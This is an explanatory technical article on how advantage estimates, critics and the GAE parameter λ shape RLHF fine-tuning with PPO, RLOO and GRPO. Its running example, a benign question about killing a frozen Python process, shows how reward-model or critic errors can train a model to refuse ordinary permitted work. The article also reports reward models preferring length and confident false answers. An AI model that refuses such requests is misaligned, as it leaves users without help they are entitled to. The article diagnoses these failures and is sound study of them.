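# How advantage estimates and value functions shape fine-tuning with reward models

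## From a reward model's score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it late, to a model that can already hold a conversation. It shifts which of the many possible answers the model tends to give, which affects their length and how often they are refusals or admissions of ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) splits the work into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

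The training program converts the reward model's score into an advantage, an estimate of how much better a response turned out than expected, and uses the advantage to update the language model. Some methods compute one advantage for the whole response, and others compute one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The advantage can be wrong even when the score is right. The same conversion is used without a reward model in tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Much of the research on advantages comes from these checkable tasks, and its results may not carry over to scores that imitate human preferences.

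### Training the reward model

The reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study on Reddit posts, labelers picked the better of two summaries of a post. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

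The reward model is itself a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number in place of next-token probabilities. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, read that number off at the last token of the response. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labelers' choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

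Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeler chose, $y_l$ the other response, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log$ of this probability, averaged over the pairs. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

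The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so developers have to choose the zero point themselves. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. This shift is the same for every prompt, and the loss doesn't prevent a reward model from scoring every response to one prompt near 10 and every response to another near −2. A score of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how other responses to the same prompt would score.

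The scores also have more ordinary flaws. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers made small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model's scores favored length more than human judgments did. Human judgments also vary. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

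### The penalty for drifting

If training pursued the score alone, the language model would sooner or later find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over next tokens, and $\theta$ is its weights. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become four times as likely as at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is usually called a "KL penalty".

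*Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most trustworthy. The study also tested progressively weaker penalties. Labelers preferred the summaries after light optimisation, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

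The best amount of restraint has to be found by tuning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A better choice of $\beta$ raised the gold score that ordinary training reached, but not to the level of the paper's own method, which retrains the reward model as the policy changes.

### Return, value and advantage

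Reinforcement learning applies to sequences of decisions, and generating text is one if each token counts as a decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and appending it to the text gives the next state. Each action can receive a reward $r_t$, but the reward model scores only finished responses, so the end-of-text token receives the whole score. A response that hits the length limit never produces that token. Lambert advises a fixed penalty in that case, because reward models score truncated text unpredictably. The drift penalty can be split by token, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and many programs apply each token's share at that token's step.

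Three quantities follow from this setup. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ to the end; RLHF programs normally count late rewards in full, without the discount usual elsewhere in reinforcement learning. The value $V(s_t)$ is the average return if the current policy completes the text from $s_t$ onwards. The advantage compares one token with that average. Write $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the average return after choosing $a_t$ and then continuing with the current policy. Then

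$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Appending a token is deterministic, so the first term is the reward for the token plus the value of the longer text, $r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage of a token is therefore the change it makes to the expected final score, plus any immediate reward.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A user asks, "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" Half the time the policy opens with "Run" and gives the right command, and half the time it opens with "Sorry" and refuses. The answer scores 11 and the refusal 10. Ignoring the drift penalty, the value of the prompt is its expected score, 10.5. "Run" raises the expected score to 11, so its advantage is +0.5, and "Sorry" lowers it to 10, so its advantage is −0.5. Every later token has an advantage of zero because the first token already determines the score.

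### The policy gradient, and why a baseline is harmless

Training should raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The advantage determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The expectation is over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling a batch and averaging.

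A cruder version of the formula puts the plain return $G_t$ where the advantage stands, and its expected value is the same. The difference between them is a baseline, an amount $b(s)$ to subtract from the return. It may depend on the text so far but not on the token under evaluation. Its average contribution to the update is zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] &= b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\
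&= b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\\
&= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the rule that the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity. The third uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. In the first line, $b(s)$ can come out of the sum only because it doesn't change with the token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove the general version for baselines that depend on anything sampled before the action.

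The frozen process example shows why a baseline is useful even though it doesn't change the average gradient. Let a single number $z$ set the odds between "Run" and "Sorry", with larger $z$ favouring "Run". At even odds, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is +0.5 for "Run" and −0.5 for "Sorry". The true gradient is 0.25, which slightly favours answering.

Without a baseline, a sampled answer contributes $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ and a sampled refusal $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The average is 0.25, as it should be, but single samples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5.25, and it takes about 440 of them before the typical error shrinks to the size of the gradient itself. Subtract the value of the prompt, 10.5, and an answer contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ while a refusal contributes $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. Every sample now gives the exact gradient.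 The scatter is variance, and a good baseline removes much of it at no cost. (Real prompts have more than two possible responses, so some always remains.)

Bias is the error that remains no matter how many samples one takes. Suppose the program uses a learned prediction of the final score, made right after the first token, instead of waiting for the score itself. The prediction is 10.1 after "Run" and 10.7 after "Sorry", both wrong. The contributions are then $(10.1-10.5)\times 0.5=-0.2$ and $(10.7-10.5)\times(-0.5)=-0.1$. Their average is −0.15, so the bias is −0.4, and the policy learns to refuse. The standard deviation is only 0.05, but more samples would not correct the direction. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance for this reason.

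### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Three algorithms account for most of the research on advantages in RLHF.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic, a second network that predicts the remaining return at every token. Zheng and colleagues fit theirs by minimising the squared gap between the predicted and actual return. PPO normally turns the predictions into advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of the critic's successive prediction errors with weights that depend on a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. PPO also limits the size of each update. It often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and it maximises $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability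 of a token with a positive advantage by more than a fifth doesn't increase the objective any further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clip because the unclipped objective leads to excessively large updates. Clipping may matter less in language models. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that it took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it hardly changed learning.

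REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the mean score of the others. Those other scores do not depend on the response being evaluated, so the three-line proof applies unchanged. Ahmadian and colleagues, who argued for using RLOO in RLHF, treat the whole response as a single action because, they reason, no true reward arrives before the end. They include the drift penalty in each score before making the comparison.

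Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clip and also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. It puts the drift penalty in the training loss, so its advantages reflect the score alone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, sampling 64 responses to each mathematics question and scoring them with a learned reward model. The paper drops the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy, and because a score that arrives only at the last token may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a much larger released model, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group averages also have biases, mostly from dividing by the standard deviation.

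The table applies the formulas to a group of four responses to the Python question. One is an answer that scored 11, and the other three are refusals that scored 10 each. $G$ is the size of the group and $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$.

| Method | Advantage | Advantage of the one answer |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with GAE | $\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l}$, with $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ | +0.5 at "Run" and 0 afterwards, if the critic is exact |
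| RLOO | $R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$ | +1 at every token |
| GRPO | $\big(R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)/\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$ | +1.73 at every token |

The sizes matter less than they seem to, since a constant factor acts like a different learning rate, though GRPO's factor changes from prompt to prompt. The more important difference is where a learned model scores the text. In all three methods, when human preferences supply the reward, the reward model scores the response as a whole. PPO's critic also scores each prefix, or unfinished part of the response. It learns from the reward model's scores on the policy's own text, not from human comparisons, so it inherits any errors in those scores and can add its own. RLOO and GRPO don't score prefixes, so they give the opening "Sorry" and the full stop at the end of the apology the same advantage.

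### One refusal and its possible causes

Suppose that after training, the model refuses the question about the frozen process almost every time. We cannot tell from the refusals alone what went wrong.

The reward may have been wrong. Suppose labelers preferred the answer, but the reward model had learned to associate the word "kill" with danger and scored the refusal 11 and the answer 10. Even a perfect advantage estimate would then move the policy towards refusing, and a better estimator would only move it there faster. Zheng and colleagues found a real error of this kind when they looked at the English comparisons on which their reward model and the human labelers disagreed most. The reward model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to responses that looked helpful but contained false claims. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi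 dish, labelers preferred a response that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that wrongly called the dish a kind of porridge. To detect such errors, developers compare scores with human choices on pairs held back from training.

The scores may instead have been right, 11 for the answer and 10 for the refusal, and the advantage wrong, as with the critic that predicted 10.1 after "Run" and 10.7 after "Sorry". Checking the reward model would not reveal this error. Developers can test for it by having the policy complete the text many times from "Run", averaging the final scores and comparing the result with the critic's prediction. The average score on this prompt also falls during training from 10.5 towards 10 as refusals take over, whereas with a wrong reward it climbs towards 11. In practice developers watch an average over thousands of prompts, so a decline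 on a few of them is easy to miss. An unlucky batch can also produce a wrong advantage, but that error comes from variance, and more samples correct it.

The remaining possibility is that the training worked correctly but the instructions to labelers were wrong. Labelers followed a written instruction to prefer a refusal whenever a request mentions killing, the reward model reproduced their choices, and the advantages were accurate. The policy therefore learned the behavior that the data rewarded, even though nobody wanted it. Neither of the tests above would detect this problem. The InstructGPT paper describes a milder mismatch in the opposite direction. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labelers producing training data put helpfulness first, while those in the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A model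 that complied with such a request would have followed its training correctly but still lost marks in the evaluation.

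## Generalised advantage estimation and where its bias comes from

A critic's error, such as the prediction of 10.7 after "Sorry" in the frozen process example, does more harm when the advantage relies more heavily on the critic. In PPO, the GAE parameter λ controls this reliance. Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on simulated robots. Language model developers adopted it along with PPO, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ.

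### From one prediction error to a weighted sum

The change in the critic's prediction from before a token to after it, plus any reward the token earns directly, is the one-step prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$, normally 1 in RLHF, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ equals the token's advantage. If the critic is inexact, $\delta_t$ also contains the errors in both of its predictions. The reward model's score for the response enters $\delta_t$ only at the last token.

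A program can bring in more of the real outcome by adding up several prediction errors in a row. Most of the predictions cancel, since each one is added in one error and subtracted in the next. Without discounting, $k$ errors add up to

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

This estimate uses $k$ steps of actual rewards and then trusts the critic for the rest. If $k$ reaches the end of the response, the critic's forecast disappears and the estimate is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. GAE averages the estimates for all values of $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step:

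$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. Collecting terms gives the form on the right, because $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate at least $l+1$ steps long, and the weights of those estimates sum to $\lambda^l$.

Here is the sum for an invented refusal of four tokens, with a final score of 10:

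| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 10.5 | 10.7 | +0.2 |
| "no" | 10.7 | 10.6 | −0.1 |
| full stop | 10.6 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| end of text | 10.3 | 10 (the score) | −0.3 |

At λ = 0, the advantage of "Sorry" is its own prediction error, +0.2, so training makes the refusal more likely. At λ = 1, the advantage is the sum of all four errors, −0.5, which equals the score minus the first prediction. At λ = 0.95 it is −0.42. At λ = 0.5 it is +0.04, so the critic's mistake still makes the advantage positive.

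A lower λ reduces the variance of the advantage estimate. Suppose that after "Run" the answer were equally likely to end with a command that stops only the frozen process, scoring 12, or one that stops every Python process on the machine, scoring 10. The average score after "Run" would still be 11, and the advantage of "Run" would still be +0.5. At λ = 1, the estimate would be +1.5 or −0.5, depending on tokens well after "Run". At λ = 0, an exact critic would give +0.5 every time, because its prediction already averages over the two endings.

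### Bias from discounting and bias from λ

The discount and λ are multiplied together in the sum, but Schulman and colleagues treat them as separate parameters because they cause bias under different conditions. A discount below 1 biases the gradient no matter how accurate the critic is, whereas λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

With an exact critic, the later prediction errors that λ shrinks average zero, so leaving them out removes only noise. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks the actual rewards, which don't average zero. Suppose the reward model gives a 10-token refusal a score of 10 and a 60-token answer a score of 11, each arriving at the end of the response. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the refusal is worth $10 \times 0.99^{10}$, about 9.0, and the answer $11 \times 0.99^{60}$, about 6.0. The policy would learn to refuse even though both the reward model and the critic were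 right. If developers subtracted 20 from every score, which the reward model's training loss permits, the answer would be worth about −4.9 and the refusal about −9.0, so the same discount would favour answering.

In the robot experiments, $\gamma$ and λ both worked best a little below 1. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Across tasks, the best λ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. Schulman and colleagues suggest this is probably because lowering λ adds far less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate. On a task where the robot had to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

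It isn't obvious that these values should carry over to text. As a rule of thumb, GAE ignores prediction errors more than about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps ahead, which is 25 steps at λ = 0.96. The walking robot earned a reward for its speed at every step, so 25 steps contained 25 real rewards. A language model at λ = 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead, and for most tokens in a long response no score arrives within that distance. (The critic's own training target can use a separate λ, for which *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) prefers 1.)

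### The error that a wrong critic adds

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, with $e(s)$ positive where the critic overrates a state. Without discounting, each prediction error becomes

$$\delta_t = \delta_t^{\pi} + e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$$

where $\delta_t^\pi$ is the prediction error of an exact critic. In the GAE sum the exact parts average to the true advantage. The error at a later state $s_{t+l+1}$ appears twice, once with weight $\lambda^l$ as the prediction after a token and once with weight $-\lambda^{l+1}$ as the prediction before the next. The two leave $(1-\lambda)\lambda^l$, so

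$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} \mid s_t,a_t\big] - A(s_t,a_t) = -e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the error there is zero and the sum stops.

The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, so it is a baseline and adds scatter but no bias. This holds as long as the program doesn't fit the critic to a batch of responses before using it to estimate their advantages. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy before the critic. They describe an extreme case in which a critic overfitted to the current batch makes every prediction error zero, so the policy learns nothing. PPO's clip treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a shifted baseline can also change the update. This effect is probably small if clipping is as rare as Ahmadian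 and colleagues found.

The sum over later states biases the gradient because the chosen token affects which states come next. A token gets too much credit if it leads to text the critic overrates, and too little if it leads to text the critic underrates. Only differences between tokens matter. If every possible next token led to text overrated by the same amount for the same number of tokens, the sum would be the same for all of them and would cancel like any other baseline. At λ = 1, the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero, so the sum disappears and errors in the critic can't bias the gradient.

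### A refusal with an overrated opening

As an illustration, suppose the critic overrates by 0.2 each of the 20 states that follow the opening token of a refusal and is exact everywhere else. Perhaps polite openings usually earned good scores on other prompts. At λ = 0.95 the opening token receives a false advantage of

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times \big(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{19}\big) = 0.2 \times \big(1 - 0.95^{20}\big) \approx 0.13$$

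At λ = 1 it receives no false advantage. The table gives the false advantage for other settings, and the weight of the real score in the advantage of a token 100 tokens before the end.

| λ | False advantage of the opening token | Weight of the real score 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The effect of the 0.13 bias depends on the real gap between the two responses' scores. If the answer scores 11 and the refusal 10, the policy behaves as if the gap were 0.87 and still learns to answer, a little more slowly. It favors the refusal only when the real gap is less than 0.13. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers would then choose the answer at most 53% of the time, so a bias of this size reverses only near-ties. An error of a full point over the same 20 states would add 0.64 and could reverse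 preferences of nearly two to one.

The push also lasts only while the critic's estimate is wrong. The critic keeps training on the actual scores of the policy's responses, and if it learns that these refusals score 10, the false advantage disappears.

The formula also implies an effect on length. Suppose the critic's values for all unfinished text are 0.2 too low. A token that ends the response avoids the error because nothing remains to predict, while the advantage estimate for a token that leads through 20 more unfinished states loses 0.13 at λ = 0.95. A critic whose values are too low everywhere therefore favours short responses, and one whose values are too high favours long ones, even if the reward model has no preference about length.

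Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, derive the same error expression with a discount included and use it to bound the bias. If the critic's error never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$ in either direction, then

$$|\text{bias}| \le \frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\max}$$

The bound is correct but loose, because it counts $-e(s_t)$ at full size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of up to 0.2, the bound on the bias is 0.37 at λ = 0.95. The bound falls only to 0.2 as λ approaches 1, even though the critic's errors do not bias the gradient in that limit.

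Hu and colleagues conclude that a larger λ makes the advantage less sensitive to the critic's errors, but their formula shows this only when there is a discount. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, its usual value in RLHF, the fraction approaches 2 for every λ below 1, so in the limit the bound is the same for λ = 0 and λ = 0.99. A more useful bound leaves out the harmless term and stops at the end of the response. If at most $m$ unfinished states lie ahead, the part of the error that can bias the gradient is no larger than $(1-\lambda^m)\,\epsilon_{\max}$. This bound is 0.13 in the refusal example, and it grows with response length.

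### Tests of λ on language models

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF doesn't require the variance reduction that GAE gains by accepting bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using a learned reward model, and compared λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward during training was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value of λ.

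They attribute the result to the model that training starts from. Earlier researchers had found high variance in text generation when they trained models from random or weak starting weights, but RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. As evidence, they measured the Llama model's next-token probabilities before reinforcement learning. After the first token, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token at each step and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They reason that gradients vary little with so few likely continuations, so a biased estimate can't reduce variance by much.

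The reward curves are better evidence for this than the token probabilities. The variance of the gradient also depends on how much the scores differ, and two responses that diverge at a single token can score very differently. The model was also least certain at the first token, which determines whether the response in the frozen process example answers or refuses. The low-variance argument is therefore weakest for this kind of choice between answering and refusing.

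The same study used GPT-4 to compare the finished models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won. "Vanilla policy gradient" is the study's term for training at λ = 1 without PPO's clipping.

| Task and starting model | PPO | Vanilla policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 29.2% | 36.4% |
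| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 32.0% | 52.3% |

The two columns differ in clipping as well as λ, but removing the clip alone hardly changed learning, so λ probably explains most of the gap. On the dialogues, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote 16.5 tokens per response on average, against 39.1 with vanilla policy gradient. A critic that underrated unfinished text would shorten responses, but this explanation is a guess because Ahmadian and colleagues don't report the critic's errors. PPO may also have lost some comparisons because its responses were short, since GPT-4 was prompted to judge the dialogues only on which response was more helpful.

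In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) used learned reward models to test different values of λ on the same two kinds of task, Reddit summaries and Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They found that 0.95 was close to optimal. Larger values sometimes sped up learning early on, but the benefit didn't last. They note that this conflicts with the 2024 result.

Their policy was smaller, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and their algorithm was a relative of PPO. It has no separate policy objective. It trains a prediction of the return after each token, and the policy's own token probabilities are part of that prediction:

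$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

Training fits $Q_\theta$ to a target that mixes real rewards and predictions according to λ, and this also changes the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that the updates match those of a modified PPO. The conflict might be explained by the difference in starting models or in algorithms. A weaker starting model may spread its probability over more tokens, which by Ahmadian and colleagues' reasoning would raise the variance and make some bias worth accepting. As for the algorithm, the noise at λ = 1 enters both the value estimates and the policy through the same target. Nobody has separated these explanations by running both algorithms on the same models, so the choice between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 remains open for learned reward models.

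Tasks with checkable answers give mixed results too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO on a handful of mathematics problems. With λ below 1, training on eight problems was stable and shortened the responses within about 40 steps. With λ = 1, training on four solvable problems also shortened the responses, but took many more steps. On four harder problems, again with λ = 1, the estimated returns grew exponentially from around step 100 while the reward stayed at −0.5. The runs used different problems, so they don't isolate the effect of λ. A constant reward also gives the policy nothing to learn from, whatever the value of λ.

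In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) generally advise against setting λ below 1, because an imperfect critic at λ = 1 makes the gradient noisier but leaves it unbiased. In their main experiments, they set λ to 1 for both the advantages and the critic's training. But on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles with checkable answers, a λ of about 0.999888 did better than 1.

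At that setting, the real score keeps about 41% of its weight over 8,000 tokens, and the false advantage in the refusal example would be less than 0.001. At 0.95, practically none of the score's weight remains after even 200 tokens. A little reliance on the critic can therefore help without adding much bias, at least when the critic's errors don't persist over thousands of tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that coarse comparisons miss the range just below 1. The 2024 experiment tested nothing between 0.95 and 1, so it doesn't show whether a value in that range would have done better still with a learned reward model.

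## Value functions that start from the reward model

When λ is below 1, the advantage depends partly on the critic's predictions for unfinished text, so the critic's initial accuracy matters. Many developers copy the critic's initial weights from the reward model, which is convenient because a reward model is already a language model that outputs one number per token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on Reddit summaries. They say it can improve the first updates to the policy and reduce its drift from the starting model.

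The reward model scores finished responses, though, whereas the critic has to predict the final score from unfinished ones. Reward-model training applies its loss only at the last token, so nothing in the training constrains the numbers the network produces at earlier tokens.

Huang and colleagues print the reward model's score after each token of one summary. The score is −4.87 after the first token and stays between about −4 and −7 for the next several. Near the end it rises through −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24 to 0.65 at the end-of-text token, which is the summary's actual score. With all their policies and reward models, the scores before the end were almost always negative. A critic copied from this reward model would start by predicting about −5 for a summary whose actual score is 0.65.

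### From low early predictions to short answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, researchers at ByteDance traced a training failure to starting the critic from a reward model. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They trained the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set λ to 0.95 and used no drift penalty. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

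The checker scores only the final answer, so it does not favour short responses. The researchers therefore plotted the advantages by token position and found that earlier tokens tended to have more positive advantages. If the critic's predictions rise along the response, most of its prediction errors are positive, and GAE adds them up. For example, if the prediction rises steadily from −5 to 0 over 100 tokens, it rises by 0.05 per token. At λ = 0.95, this adds about 1.0 to the advantage of the first token and 0.4 to that of a token 10 steps from the end, whether the answer is right or wrong.

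The researchers conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and so writes less. This explanation is incomplete, because a bonus that is the same for every possible next token acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The critic can shorten responses only if it scores some next tokens higher than others. It probably does so because its score depends on how unfinished the text looks.

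Suppose the critic predicts −1 while the response is still reasoning and 0 once it has stated an answer, and that the true expected score is 0 in both cases. A token that begins the answer raises the prediction by 1, so its advantage is +1. A token that begins another 100 tokens of checking leaves the prediction at −1. The prediction rises only 100 tokens later, and GAE with λ = 0.95 weights that rise by $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Even if the checking raised the expected score to 0.4, its advantage would be less than 0.01, so the policy would learn to answer at once. At λ = 1, the checking would have an advantage of +1.4 and the immediate answer +1, which correctly ranks checking higher.

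Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company, describe an outcome that fits this mechanism. After training with ordinary PPO, their model answered questions directly, without reasoning. (A short refusal could benefit in the same way, but neither study measured refusals.)

### The fading of the final score

The ByteDance researchers also blame the way GAE passes the final score back through the response. At token $t$ of a response that ends at $T$, the final score has a weight of about $\lambda^{T-t}$, which at λ = 0.95 is practically zero for most of a response thousands of tokens long. They argue that early tokens therefore can't receive the reward signal.

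This loses information for the policy only if the critic hasn't already learned it. If a mistake at token 50 of a 5,000-token solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20%, and the possible scores are 1 and −1, the expected score falls from 0.2 to −0.6. An exact critic lowers its prediction by 0.8 at that token, and this drop enters the token's advantage at full weight, so it doesn't matter that the final score has faded. A critic that can't recognise the mistake doesn't lower its prediction, and the eventual −1 has almost no weight 4,950 tokens earlier, so the token receives almost no penalty.

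The critic therefore has to learn from real scores, but a low λ can slow this down too. PPO implementations often compute the critic's training target from the same GAE sum, as $V(s_t)+\hat A_t$. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early state consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for roughly the next 20 tokens. If correct values spread back from the end by 20 tokens per batch, they would take 400 batches to cross an 8,000-token response. The real process may be faster because a neural network generalises between positions, but the critic's wrong initial predictions can still last a long time. At λ = 1, the target for every state is the actual return, and training the critic becomes ordinary regression.

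### Value pretraining and separate settings of λ

The ByteDance researchers call their remedy value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It begins with value pretraining, in which they sample responses from a fixed policy and train the critic on the actual returns until its error is low. They then start training the policy. During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret the quick phase as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens improve the odds of a correct answer. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

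More value pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted in the run with the most pretraining.

VC-PPO also separates the two uses of λ. The critic's targets use 1, and the policy's advantages use a lower value, 0.95 by default. These are the AIME results with a context of about 8,000 tokens:

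| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The researchers then varied the policy's λ and kept the critic's at 1:

| λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The two tables may report some of the same runs. The run without separate λ settings has the same scores as the run with the policy's λ at 1, both on AIME and on a set of graduate-level science questions. The full method's 41.9% matches the run at 0.99, although the paper gives the full method's setting as 0.95. If the run without separate settings used λ = 1 for both models, it shows that the policy did worse at 1 but doesn't test whether a low λ harms the critic. The gain over ordinary PPO doesn't settle this either, because VC-PPO also changes the critic's starting point.

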